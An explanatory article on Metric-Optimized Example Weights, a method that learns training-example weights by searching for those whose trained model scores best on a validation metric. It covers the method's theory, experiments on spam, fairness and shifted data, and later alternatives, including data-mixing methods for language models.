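# Metric-Optimized Example Weights: learning training weights from the metric that matters

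## Why training can miss the goal, and how weighting examples can help

Metric-optimized example weights (MOEW) is a method for training a machine-learning model to do well on the measure by which people will later judge it, even when that measure is too difficult for a training algorithm to optimize directly. Each training example has a non-negative weight that sets how much the model's error on that example counts. The method searches for good weights by checking how well the resulting model performs on a separate, smaller set of labelled data. Sen Zhao, Mahdi Milani Fard, Harikrishna Narasimhan and Maya Gupta of Google AI introduced it in *Metric-Optimized Example Weights* (2019), which they first posted in May 2018 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019.

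Training usually means adjusting a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, to minimize the training loss, an error score summed over the training examples. Standard algorithms minimize the loss by following its slope downhill, so it has to be reasonably smooth. The test metric, by which people judge the finished model, often is not smooth, and a low loss does not always mean a good score on that metric. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) describes a dataset with 95 negative examples and 5 positive ones. A classifier that always predicts "negative" is right 95% of the time, but it finds none of the positives and scores zero on the F-measure, a common metric that combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

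Suppose a model that ranks search results does badly in one country, so an engineer raises the weight of that country's data by hand. Results there improve, but results in another country may get worse. The training loss is a sum over examples from every country, so a country with little data contributes little to it. The test metric is the measure the team used to judge that the country was doing badly. If the countries' shares of the training data differ from their shares of the users the model will serve, there is also a distribution shift, which means that the training data differs from the data the model will face. The engineer can find out whether the new weight has made results worse elsewhere only by measuring them on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples from the same distribution as the test data. MOEW uses this set to choose the weights.

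### Importance weighting and what it leaves out

Statisticians already had a principled answer to distribution shift. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied the case in which inputs arrive in different proportions at test time but the relation between an input and its label stays the same. The remedy, importance weighting, is to multiply each training example's loss by p_test(x) / p_train(x), which is how much likelier the input x is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, work through the reason. The average of the weighted loss over the training distribution is

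∫ [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] · loss(x, y) · p_train(x) · p(y | x) dx dy.

The two factors p_train(x) cancel, leaving the average unweighted loss over the test distribution. So with enough training data, minimizing the weighted loss is the same as minimizing the unweighted loss on the test distribution.

According to Shimodaira, the density ratio is the best weight in large samples only when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. If some setting does reproduce it, uniform weighting is best. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where, but a model that can follow the whole curve has no such error to shift. Kimura and Hino describe importance weighting as numerically unstable on small samples. The usual fixes, such as raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, make the results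 more stable but add some bias.

Zhao and colleagues were concerned that importance weighting ignores the metric. The density ratio depends only on the training and test distributions, so the weights are the same whether the goal is accuracy, precision or similar error rates across groups. They illustrate this with a simulated dataset that has two features, each between 0 and 1. Training examples are concentrated toward 1 on both features, and test examples toward 0. The metric is precision at 95% recall, which is the share of flagged examples that are positive when the classifier's threshold is low enough to catch 95% of all positives. Uniform weighting reaches 20.8%, importance weighting 21.8% and MOEW 23.2%, while the best possible classifier would reach 25%.

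The MOEW weights in this simulation are higher for negative examples than for positive ones, and higher near the centre of the square that the two features span. Higher weights for negatives make sense because, with recall fixed at 95%, precision depends only on how many negatives the classifier wrongly flags.

Part of MOEW's 1.4-point gain over importance weighting may come simply from less extreme weights, and the simulation does not separate that from the benefit of fitting the weights to the metric. Importance weighting uses the density ratio, which for the simulation's beta distributions is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) / (x₁x₂). A training example at (0.1, 0.1) gets a weight of 81, and one at (0.9, 0.9) gets 1/81. The ratio grows without limit as x₁ and x₂ approach zero, and its variance over the training data is infinite. This is close to a worst case for the instability that Kimura and Hino describe.

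### A metric rewritten as a weighted loss

Theorem 1 of the paper is the reason to think that weights can serve a metric as well as correct a shift. It covers metrics that one can compute from a handful of average losses:

M(θ) = Ψ(φ₁(θ), …, φ_K(θ)).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, each φₖ is the average of some per-example loss over the test distribution, and Ψ is the formula that combines these averages. Precision has this form because it equals (p − φ₂) / (p + φ₁ − φ₂), where p is the share of positives in the data, φ₁ is the share of all examples that the classifier wrongly labels positive, and φ₂ is the share that it wrongly labels negative. The F-measure and various fairness metrics also have this form.

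The theorem has several conditions:

- Each φₖ is strictly convex in θ, which means bowl-shaped, with at most one lowest point.
- All the φₖ come from one underlying loss L, multiplied by different non-negative costs cₖ(x, y) on the examples.
- Ψ is concave and falls whenever any of the average losses rises. (A second family, in which Ψ is a ratio, reduces to this one.)
- The training and test distributions have the same support: whatever can occur in one can occur in the other.

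Under these conditions some weight function w(x, y) exists for which θ*, the parameters that maximize M, are the unique minimum of

E_train[ w(x, y) · L(h(x; θ), y) ],

where h(x; θ) is the model's output and E_train is the average over the training distribution. Ordinary training with those weights would therefore produce the model that is best on the metric.

The proof starts from a property of concave functions: each is the lower envelope of its tangent planes. At any point the metric equals the smallest of many linear expressions, each of the form "constant minus Σ βₖφₖ", with positive slopes βₖ. Maximizing the metric thus means maximizing over θ the minimum over β. The expression is concave in θ and convex in β, so a standard theorem lets one swap the maximum and the minimum, and it follows that for some fixed slopes β*ₖ the best parameters θ* also minimize the plain sum Σ β*ₖφₖ. That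 sum is already a weighted loss, but on the test distribution. The cancellation from importance weighting moves it to the training distribution, and the weight becomes

w(x, y) = [p_test(x, y) / p_train(x, y)] × Σₖ β*ₖ cₖ(x, y).

The density ratio corrects for the shift. The sum on the right is a cost, and it is the only term that depends on the metric.

Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%, that the two are equally common at test time, and that the metric counts an error on B as twice as bad as an error on A. Within each group, training and test data look alike. The weights are

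- for A: (0.5 / 0.9) × 1 = 0.556
- for B: (0.5 / 0.1) × 2 = 10

Group B makes up a tenth of the training data but now supplies two thirds of the total weight. Importance weighting alone would have given each B example a weight of 5, leaving the groups with equal shares of the total.

In this calculation, the relative importance of errors on A and B was known from the start, because the metric is a fixed weighted sum of errors. When Ψ is curved, the slopes β*ₖ depend on where the best model lies. Suppose the metric is instead the geometric mean of the accuracies on A and B, the square root of their product. The lower the accuracy on B, the more a further error there reduces the metric. If the best model is right 90% of the time on A and 60% on B, errors on B reduce the metric 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as much as errors on A, and the weights should be 13.5 to 1 rather than 18 to 1. But these accuracies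 are unknown until the best model has been found, and the weights were meant to help find it.

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues had faced this circular problem with the F-measure. They showed that optimizing it reduces to ordinary classification with different penalties for false positives and false negatives, and that the right penalties are unknown beforehand. They therefore trained several classifiers with different penalties and kept the one with the best F-measure. With two classes, only the balance between the two penalties is unknown, so trying a range of values is enough, and the guarantee on the result depends on how finely the values are spaced. MOEW extends this trial and selection to metrics with no usable formula and to shifted data.

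### How far the theorem reaches

The paper uses precision to illustrate the theorem's class of metrics, but precision does not meet the theorem's conditions. The paper writes it with 0-1 losses, which count each prediction as 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Such a loss jumps as the parameters change and is not convex. This matters less for precision, because the step from the metric to a weighted loss does not require convexity. If t is the best precision that any available classifier attains, the expression p(1 − t) − tφ₁ − (1 − t)φ₂ equals zero for that classifier and is zero or less for every other. The best classifier therefore also minimizes a weighted count of errors, in which a false positive has weight t and a false negative has weight 1 − t. The result of Puthiya Parambath and colleagues for the F-measure likewise holds on any dataset and for any class of classifiers.

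Practical training, however, replaces the 0-1 loss with a smoother function called a surrogate loss. Weights that are right for counting errors may not be right for the surrogate. Convexity in θ also fails for neural networks with hidden layers, some of which Zhao and colleagues trained in their experiments. For such models, the theorem is a good reason to try weighting, but it doesn't guarantee that weighting will work.

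The condition of equal support matters because if the training data held no examples from group B, no weight could make up for their absence. Having very few examples would also cause problems. If B made up 0.1% of the training data instead of 10%, its weight in the calculation above would be 1,000, and a few mislabelled examples from B could distort the whole model.

Large networks pose a different difficulty, related to Shimodaira's condition. The theorem concerns averages over a whole distribution, but training uses a finite sample, and a large enough network can classify every example in that sample correctly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a marked effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of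 the weightings had an effect indistinguishable from that of no weighting. On a given test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, while runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each "model" was a majority vote of nine runs, but it leaves little room for a lasting effect of the weights. The effect also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases.

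*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect of the weights fades. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores part of the effect, but the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of an unrelated penalty. Another option is to stop training early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models that early phase mathematically, so far only for squared loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer, when the model has too few parameters to fit every training example and the weights still matter. The case for MOEW is strongest in that setting, with small models that cannot avoid some errors.

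Even when all its conditions hold, Theorem 1 proves only that suitable weights exist. The right w may be a complicated function of input and label, while MOEW searches among weight functions with a few adjustable parameters and retrains the model for each candidate. Researchers now pose the same nested problem at a much larger scale. *Less is More* (2026) studies how to mix sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and CommonCrawl for pre-training large models, with one weight per source chosen to minimize the trained model's loss on a validation set. In MOEW, the target can instead be a black-box metric, which a program can compute for a trained model but which has no gradient to guide the search.

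## How the method learns its weights

MOEW solves two problems, one nested inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary training on weighted data. Given a weight function w with parameters α, a standard algorithm finds the model parameters that minimize the weighted loss over the training set T:

θ̂(α) = argmin_θ Σ_{j ∈ T} w(xⱼ, yⱼ; α) · L(h(xⱼ; θ), yⱼ).  (1)

The outer problem is to pick the α whose trained model scores best on the validation set:

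α̂ = argmax_α M̂(θ̂(α)),  (2)

where M̂ is the test metric computed on the validation examples. Each α leads to a trained model and each trained model has a score, so the outer problem is to find the highest point of a function that takes a full training run to evaluate once.

Zhao and colleagues use the validation set to choose the weight function's parameters and fit the model to the training set. Fitting the model directly to the validation set would be simpler, since that set already comes from the right distribution, but a model with many parameters could overfit a small set and then do badly on new data. In their experiment with handwritten digits, they fitted the largest classifier's nearly 40,000 parameters to 55,000 training images. They used the 5,000 validation images only to choose the weight function's 10 parameters.

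### The weight function

The weight of an example with features x and label y is

w(x, y; α) = c · π(y) · sigmoid(z(x, y) · α).  (3)

The factor π(y) is the share of label y in the validation data divided by its share in the training data. In one of the paper's spam-detection experiments, spam made up 25% of the training examples and 5% of the validation examples, so π is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 for spam and 0.95 / 0.75 ≈ 1.27 for non-spam. A user can replace π(y) with any other baseline weighting.

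The embedding z(x, y) is a short list of d numbers that summarizes the example together with its label, and α is a list of the same length. Their dot product, z · α, is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1, so no weight is negative. An example with z · α = 3 gets a factor of 0.95, and one with z · α = −3 gets 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The constant c normalizes the weights over the training set or a batch of it.

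If α is zero, the sigmoid equals one half for every example, so the weights vary only with the baseline π. Moving α away from zero shifts weight toward examples that lie in one direction of the embedding. In Theorem 1, the ideal weight was a density ratio multiplied by a cost. The baseline π covers only the part of the density ratio that comes from the labels, so the sigmoid has to approximate the rest of the ratio and the cost with d adjustable parameters.

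Because z depends on the label as well as the features, two examples with identical features can have different weights. The weight function is used only during training, so it doesn't matter that the labels of new inputs are unknown.

The embedding usually comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct the input from what got through. For a dataset of 95 features about American communities and their crime rates, the layers had 96, 10, 4, 10 and 96 units. The 95 features and the label go in, and the four numbers in the middle layer are z. Training minimizes

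λ · (error in reconstructing x) + (1 − λ) · (error in reconstructing y),

and Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 throughout, which gives the single label as much importance as all the features together. For the digits they skipped the autoencoder and used the class label itself as a 10-dimensional embedding, so that each digit had its own weight.

An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, without using the metric. A feature that matters a great deal to the metric but little to the reconstruction may therefore be missing from z, and no choice of α can then recover it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that an embedding trained to discriminate between labels would work better, and that a few meaningful features would be easier to interpret, but they tested neither idea.

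### The search for α

The validation score usually has no useful slope in α and can have several separate peaks, so the search uses only the scores themselves. Zhao and colleagues use GP-BUCB, a batched form of a method that combines a Gaussian process with optimistic guesses. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that takes the scores at the values of α already tried and predicts the score at every other value, with a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near the values already tried and grows with distance from them.

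The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of α values, usually 20, at random from a ball around zero.
2. Train one model for each α and compute its validation score. These runs can go in parallel.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
4. Choose the α with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the upper end of the prediction interval.
5. Pretend that a run at this α produced a pessimistic score, the lower end of the interval. Refit the Gaussian process and choose the next α, until the new batch is full.
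6. Train the new batch, replace the pretended scores with real ones, and go back to step 3. After the last batch, keep the model with the best real validation score.

The paper's intervals cover 68.3% of the predicted distribution, or one standard deviation on each side of the mean. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a score of 0.70 with a deviation of 0.04 at one point, and 0.72 with a deviation of 0.01 at another. The optimistic estimates are 0.74 and 0.73, so the search picks the first point, whose mean is lower but more uncertain. It then adds 0.66, one deviation below the mean, to the data as a temporary score for that point. Refitting lowers the predictions around the point and narrows their deviations, so the second point may now have the highest optimistic estimate. Without the temporary score, the formula would pick the same α 20 times. If the real score at the first point turns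 out to be 0.75, the next batch will tend to gather around it.

The widths of the two intervals control how far the search spreads, and they seem to matter little as long as they are not zero. On a wine price prediction task, the test error was 47.07 with both widths at zero and between 46.28 and 46.46 at four settings from 75% to 99.999%.

Most of the paper's experiments trained 200 models, in 10 batches of 20, to produce one final model. With 20 machines, this takes about as long as training 10 models in a row. Zhao and colleagues used networks with one or two small hidden layers, for which 200 runs take little compute.

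### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Choosing the best of many models on a small validation set carries a risk of its own: the winner may owe its score to luck. Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the damage. Let α* be the best α in a ball of radius 1, judged on the whole test distribution, and α̂ the candidate with the best validation score. With probability at least 1 − δ,

M(θ̂(α*)) − M(θ̂(α̂)) ≤ (σ L_Ψ √K / √N) · ( √(4d ln(N/σ²) + 8 ln(2K/δ)) + 3L_φ ).

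N is the number of validation examples, d is the length of α, and K is the number of average losses that the metric combines. σ bounds the noise in the per-example losses and can be set to 0.5 if each loss lies between 0 and 1. L_Ψ limits how fast the metric can change with the average losses, and L_φ limits how fast the trained model's average losses can change with α.

Up to constants and further logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks like √(d log N / N). This rate does not depend on the number of model parameters, which supports using the validation set to choose only α. Quadrupling the number of validation examples roughly halves the bound, and quadrupling d roughly doubles it.

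The bound is numerically weak. In the communities and crime experiment, where d = 4 and N = 500, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for the simplest possible metric, a single average loss with L_Ψ = 1, and without the L_φ term. L_φ is also hard to know because it depends on the model, the training algorithm and the training data. It may be very large if a slight change in the weights can make a neural network converge to a quite different solution.

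The theorem also covers a different search from the one in the experiments. It assumes a search that tries every point of a grid fine enough that each α in the ball is within 3σ/√N of a grid point. The proof shows that this takes at most (√N/σ)ᵈ points, which is 4 million for d = 4, N = 500 and σ = 0.5. A better-arranged grid could be smaller, but comparing volumes shows that it would still need at least 49,000 points. Zhao and colleagues trained 50 models in this experiment. Only experiments can show whether 50 well-chosen models come close to the best α, since that depends on how smooth the validation score is.

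The theorem compares MOEW only with the best α in equation 3, not with the best possible model. Even that α may be poor if the embedding has lost important information.

### Cheaper ways to find the weights

Two hundred training runs are practical for a network with 20 hidden units but not for most large networks. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) had already addressed the same nested problem with about three times the computation of a single run. Their algorithm adjusts the weights during training instead of after it. At each step, it takes a small batch of training examples and works out how giving each one slightly more weight would change the loss on a clean validation set. Examples that would lower the validation loss get a positive weight, and all others get zero.

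The algorithm weights each training example by comparing its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, with the validation gradient. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 1) and three training examples have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Their dot products with the validation gradient are 2, 1 and −2. The algorithm sets the negative value to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, giving weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

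This saving comes with two limitations. The method needs the gradient of the validation loss, so the loss must be smooth and cannot be a black-box metric. The method also chooses weights based on the effect of a single training step, and an example that helps at that step may hurt by the end of training.

Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022), in *FORML*, apply the same idea to fairness. Their algorithm keeps one weight per example and updates it during training with the gradient of a smooth fairness loss on held-out data. They also tested MOEW on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, aiming to recognize every class equally well. On CIFAR-10, uniform weighting reached 95.3% accuracy with a gap of 8.8 points between the best- and worst-recognized classes. FORML narrowed the gap to 8.0 points at 95.2% accuracy. MOEW widened it to 23.1 points and reached only 83.1% accuracy, compared with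 93.8% for random weights. On CIFAR-100, MOEW's accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 77.8% for uniform weighting.

This is the most damaging result for MOEW in the literature on its successors. The model was ResNet-18, which is large enough to fit its training images almost perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that weights lose their effect in such networks, which would explain MOEW doing no better than uniform training, but not its loss of 12 points. The weights may have been so uneven that much of the data had little effect on training, or the search may have gone wrong in some other way. Too few search batches are an unlikely cause, since Yan and colleagues ran 20 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100.

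### Solving for the weights without retraining

Two of MOEW's inventors, Narasimhan and Milani Fard, later helped develop an alternative that trains the model only once and replaces the search with linear equations. Their paper, *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Iterative Example Weighting* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), describes the MOEW formulation as "a difficult non-convex problem that is hard to analyze".

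When the metric is a weighted sum of correct predictions in each class, the method looks for training weights such that, for any classifier, the weighted count of correct training predictions equals the metric on the validation set. Each classifier gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, so with as many suitable classifiers as weights, one can solve for the weights. The classifiers can be very crude because they are used only to supply these equations.

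Suppose two classes make up 60% and 40% of the training data but 30% and 70% of the validation data, and the metric is accuracy. A classifier that always predicts class 1 is right on 60% of the training data and scores 0.3 on the validation data, so 0.6 · w₁ = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.5. One that always predicts class 2 gives 0.4 · w₂ = 0.7 and w₂ = 1.75. These weights equal π(y) in equation 3, and we can find them by measuring the metric twice, without any training.

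The method then multiplies an existing model's class probabilities by these weights and predicts the class with the larger product. If the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, the products are 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.525, so the prediction changes to class 2. This is a form of post-shift, which changes a trained classifier's decisions without retraining it. To let the weights vary across the data, Hiranandani and colleagues divide the data into clusters and solve for one weight per class in each cluster. For curved metrics such as the F-measure, they repeat the procedure, each time using a linear approximation of the metric near the current classifier, and combine the resulting classifiers into a randomized one.

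The method's clearest success was on Adience, a set of face photographs. The researchers trained a model to recognize gender in younger people and tested it on older ones. Its F-measure was 0.815, compared with 0.781 for fine-tuning the model on the validation set, 0.773 for the method of Ren and colleagues, and 0.760 for plain training. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the margins were small. In a task with unreliable training labels, the method's geometric mean of per-class accuracies was 0.685, compared with 0.682 for adaptive surrogates, another method from Gupta's group. On a black-box fairness metric, the method scored 0.822, compared with 0.812 for both adaptive surrogates and a simple tuning of the decision threshold.

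Hiranandani and colleagues cite MOEW but did not compare their method with it, so these figures do not show which is better. Their method also applies to a narrower class of metrics, because its equations require a metric that depends only on how many examples of each class the model assigns to each class. The score in MOEW's spam experiment does not qualify, because it counts the money saved by each blocked result. Post-shift also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model learns nothing new about a group it predicts poorly.

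### Weighting data for language models

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes choosing training data for language models as a two-level problem of the same form as equations 1 and 2, and says that solving it directly is often impractical. Recent methods avoid the heavy computation in different ways.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight function close to equation 3. They study reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. A fixed text-embedding model turns each training example into 4,608 numbers. The weight is a linear function of these numbers, passed through a smooth curve that keeps the result positive. To learn the function, they compute the gradient of the target score back through long stretches of training. They report that looking only about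 one step ahead makes the results much worse, which counts against the shortcut of Ren and colleagues.

Learning a separate weight for each of about 155,000 preference examples, with science, mathematics and coding questions as the target set, reduced the loss on unseen questions from 0.663 to 0.557. The weight function, with its 4,609 parameters, did about as well as separate weights in a smaller comparison. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, so the compute-heavy step of learning the weights need not be repeated at full size. Both approaches learn far more values than the handful in MOEW's α. The search method must therefore be part of the reason α is so small, since 200 scores are too few to explore thousands of dimensions, while a gradient gives a direction in all of them at once.

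In another experiment, Driss and colleagues tested the central idea of MOEW, which is to use the metric to choose the example weights and leave the training loss unchanged. The goal was to rank language models in the same order as human judges. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.541, and training directly on a smooth version of the correlation gave only 0.325. Keeping the ordinary training loss and using the smooth correlation to choose the weights raised the result to 0.625. Choosing the weights to minimize the ordinary loss on the target set gave 0.565, so most of the gain over ordinary training came from using the correlation instead of the loss to choose the weights.

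*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) learns one weight for each of 17 text sources while training a single small model. Its search took 1.3 GPU-hours, compared with 71.9 for CLIMB and 720.5 for RegMix, two earlier methods that train many small models. A billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture averaged 48.2 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 47.5 and 47.2 for the other two methods. FastMix uses only a one-step lookahead, apparently without the harm that Driss and colleagues saw, perhaps because a weight shared by a whole source averages out much of the noise.

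Like the other gradient methods, FastMix needs a smooth target. Tan and colleagues tried to estimate gradients from discrete metrics such as accuracy by changing the weights slightly and measuring the change in score. The estimates were so noisy that the search rarely converged, and they advise extreme caution with black-box metrics. MOEW's Gaussian process avoids this problem because it compares scores at points far apart and never estimates a gradient.

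A search of that kind is still used when only scores are available. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *DUET*, consider a company that cannot read its users' encrypted conversations with a chatbot and sees only their ratings. A Gaussian process proposes proportions for the training topics, the company fine-tunes a model on that mixture, and the rating goes back into the Gaussian process. Within each topic, a separate score picks out the more useful examples. In tests with nine topics and an 8-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues began with 50 random mixtures and then ran 10 rounds of guided search, which found better mixtures than methods that rely on the training data alone. The search remains practical because each round fine-tunes an existing model on 10,000 examples instead of training a new one from scratch.

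## What the experiments found on shifted data and fairness

Zhao and colleagues tested MOEW on five real datasets, two from a large internet company and three public ones covering crime rates, handwritten digits and wine prices. They repeated every experiment 100 times and reported averages with 95% error margins. They tuned each model's architecture and settings without example weights, then kept those choices fixed, so any benefit from tuning went to uniform weighting. MOEW keeps the best of 50 or 200 trained models, so they also trained that many for each rival method, from different random starting points, and kept the one with the best validation score.

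This is much fairer than comparing MOEW with a single run, but MOEW still has more varied models to choose from, because it changes the weights between runs, and restarts with the same weights often end in similar models. Some of MOEW's gain may come from this variety. Only the digits experiment included a comparison method that used random weights.

### Spam and web pages

In the spam task, the company wanted to block spam results, especially expensive ones, without blocking legitimate results that many people see. The metric was the money saved by blocking spam, divided by the number of impressions (times shown) of wrongly blocked legitimate results. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 5% of the validation set. They used 180,000 examples for training, 10,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing, and scaled the scores so that uniform weighting averaged 1.

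In the first study, spam was five times as common in the training data as in the rest of the data. Importance weighting scored 1.210 and MOEW scored 1.849. When only the label frequencies differ, the importance weights equal the baseline π(y) in equation 3. MOEW therefore started from importance weighting, and its further gain came from the learned sigmoid factor.

In the second study, large providers supplied half of the training data but a fifth of the validation and test data. Importance weighting scored 1.010, almost the same as uniform weighting, while MOEW scored 8.057. Correcting the shift alone helped little here, so nearly all of MOEW's gain must have come from something else, most likely fitting the weights to the metric.

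A classifier can score 8 without saving the company eight times as much money. Suppose one classifier saves $100 and blocks legitimate results with a total of 100 impressions, for a score of 1. Another that saves the same $100 but blocks legitimate results with only 12 impressions scores 8.3. That is a real improvement, since sparing popular legitimate results was one of the goals. But the denominator is so small that blocking one more legitimate result with 12 impressions would halve the score. We can only infer whether this happened, because Zhao and colleagues do not report the savings and the impressions separately.

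A few unusually high runs probably don't explain MOEW's high average. If the error margins are the usual 1.96 standard errors, MOEW's scores had a standard deviation of about 4.7 and a mean of 8.1. Relative to the mean, that spread is no wider than under uniform weighting, where the standard deviation was 0.63 and the mean was 1. The average could still be high because the denominator was small in most runs.

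The gain on web page quality was far smaller. Human raters had marked the 62,000 training pages as high or low quality. The validation and test sets had 10,000 pages each, with finer ratings from 0 to 1. The metric was the average rating of the 40% of pages that the model selected. MOEW raised this average from 0.7113 to 0.7176, which is equivalent to replacing about 25 pages rated 0 with pages rated 1 among the 4,000 selected test pages.

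The difference is about 16 times the error margin of either score, so it is not noise. MOEW assumes that the validation set matches the test set. Here the training pages were the oldest, the test pages were the newest, and the validation pages were in between, so the two sets did not quite match, but MOEW still helped. Companies that train on past data to serve future users usually face the same mismatch.

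### Fairness across communities

The fairness experiment used a linear classifier to predict whether each of 1,994 American communities had a violent crime rate above 0.28 on the dataset's normalized scale. Zhao and colleagues divided the communities into four "racial groups" by the white share of their population, with boundaries at 63%, 84% and 94%. The groups consist of communities rather than people, and a false positive is a lower-crime community that the classifier labels as high-crime. The fairness violation is the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates among the four groups.

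The fairness experiments used two approaches. The first used a single threshold for all groups, chosen for accuracy, and MOEW searched for weights that minimized the fairness violation. The second, post-shift, gave each group its own threshold, set to equalize the false positive rates on the training data, and MOEW searched for weights that maximized accuracy. Both methods trained 50 models.

| Data | Thresholds | Weighting | Accuracy | Fairness violation |
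|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Single | Uniform | 86.82% | 79.23% |
| Matching | Single | MOEW | 86.84% | 57.74% |
| Matching | Post-shift | Uniform | 79.12% | 12.26% |
| Matching | Post-shift | MOEW | 79.95% | 10.06% |
| Shifted | Single | Importance | 85.59% | 37.53% |
| Shifted | Single | MOEW | 85.59% | 37.78% |
| Shifted | Post-shift | Importance | 72.46% | 6.63% |
| Shifted | Post-shift | MOEW | 72.33% | 4.61% |

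A violation of 79% means that the classifier wrongly flagged at least 79% of the lower-crime communities in one group and at most 21% in another. MOEW reduced the gap by 21 points to 58% without reducing accuracy, but one group still had a false positive rate of at least 58%, and few people would call either classifier fair. MOEW's results also varied widely between runs, with an estimated standard deviation of about 24 points, based on the error margin. A sizable share of individual runs would have done no better than the average for uniform weighting.

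Separate thresholds narrowed the gap much more than weighting did. With uniform weights, post-shift reduced the gap from 79% to 12%, but accuracy fell by 7.7 points, or about 38 of the 500 test communities. Adding MOEW reduced the gap to 10% and recovered 0.8 points of accuracy, or about four communities.

At these lower levels, chance accounts for part of the measured gap. Suppose each group had 80 lower-crime communities in the test set and the classifier's true false positive rate was 10% in every group. The measured rates would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the highest and lowest of the four would differ by about 7 points on average. The true violation may therefore be close to zero when the measured violation is 5% to 10% on a test set of this size. The averages over 100 runs can still show that one method does better than another.

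Zhao and colleagues created the shifted data by sampling communities by population, so that those above the median made up 76% of the training data but only 40% of the validation and test data. MOEW tied with importance weighting except on the post-shift violation, which was 4.61% for MOEW and 6.63% for importance weighting. Importance weighting had the advantage of using the exact shift, whereas MOEW had to learn a correction through its four-number embedding. The paper reports no result for uniform weighting on the shifted data, so it is unclear whether either method improved on ordinary training.

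### The worst digit and the worst price range

In two other experiments, the goal was to improve performance on the group where the model did worst. For handwritten digits, the metric was the highest of the ten per-digit error rates. With small networks, MOEW clearly beat both the best of 200 models with uniform weights and the best of 200 with random weights, so training many varied models cannot alone explain the gain here. Choosing α with the Gaussian process also worked better than drawing it at random. The search gave more weight to 2, 5, 8 and 9, the digits on which the uniformly weighted model made the most errors.

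In the wine experiment, a small network predicted the price of a bottle from its quality score and 39 yes-or-no characteristics. The metric was the average percentage error in the worst of four price ranges. The best of 200 uniformly weighted models had an error of 52.00%, and MOEW with an eight-dimensional embedding reduced it to 46.33%. For a $50 bottle, those errors equal about $26 and $23.

Restarts alone recovered about two thirds of this gain, as the best of 1,000 uniformly weighted models had an error of 48.27%. MOEW still had a lower error with only 200 models, and its error fell further with more. But this comparison suggests that a team whose models vary a lot between runs should first try training more of them and selecting on the right metric, which requires no weight function.

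### Overfitting to the validation set

Zhao and colleagues used the wine experiment to check whether the winning models had scored well on the validation data by chance. They raised the number of search batches from 5 to 50, so they were choosing from up to 1,000 models. The validation and test errors both fell, and the gap between them did not widen. In the web page experiment, the validation and test scores of the 200 candidates had a correlation of 0.97.

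They also varied the embedding from 2 to 30 dimensions while keeping the number of models at 200. Test error fell as the embedding grew to about 8 dimensions. Beyond 14, even the validation score got worse, because 200 models were too few to find good weights in so large a space.

Overfitting seemed slightly worse with small embeddings, although the bound in Theorem 2 grows with the number of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues explain that in many dimensions the search mostly explores, so it has little chance to find high validation scores, including those that are high by chance. Theorem 2 assumes an exhaustive search, which would not have this limitation.

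These checks used validation sets of 10,000 examples or more. Zhao and colleagues report no such check for the crime experiment, which had only 500 validation examples. Hiranandani and colleagues, who fit their weights without retraining, saw overfitting when they reduced the validation set for their face photographs to 100 examples.

### Why weights lose their effect in flexible models

MOEW's advantage on the digits shrank as the network grew from 10 hidden units to 50, as Zhao and colleagues had expected. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied the extreme case, in which a model can fit every training example. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training with uniform weights.)

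Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every input and is trained with squared loss on two examples, labeled 1 and 2. Equal weights give θ = 1.5, while weights of 10 to 1 give θ of about 1.09. If the model instead has a separate parameter for each example, training ends with predictions of 1 and 2 for any positive weights. The weights then affect only how fast it gets there.

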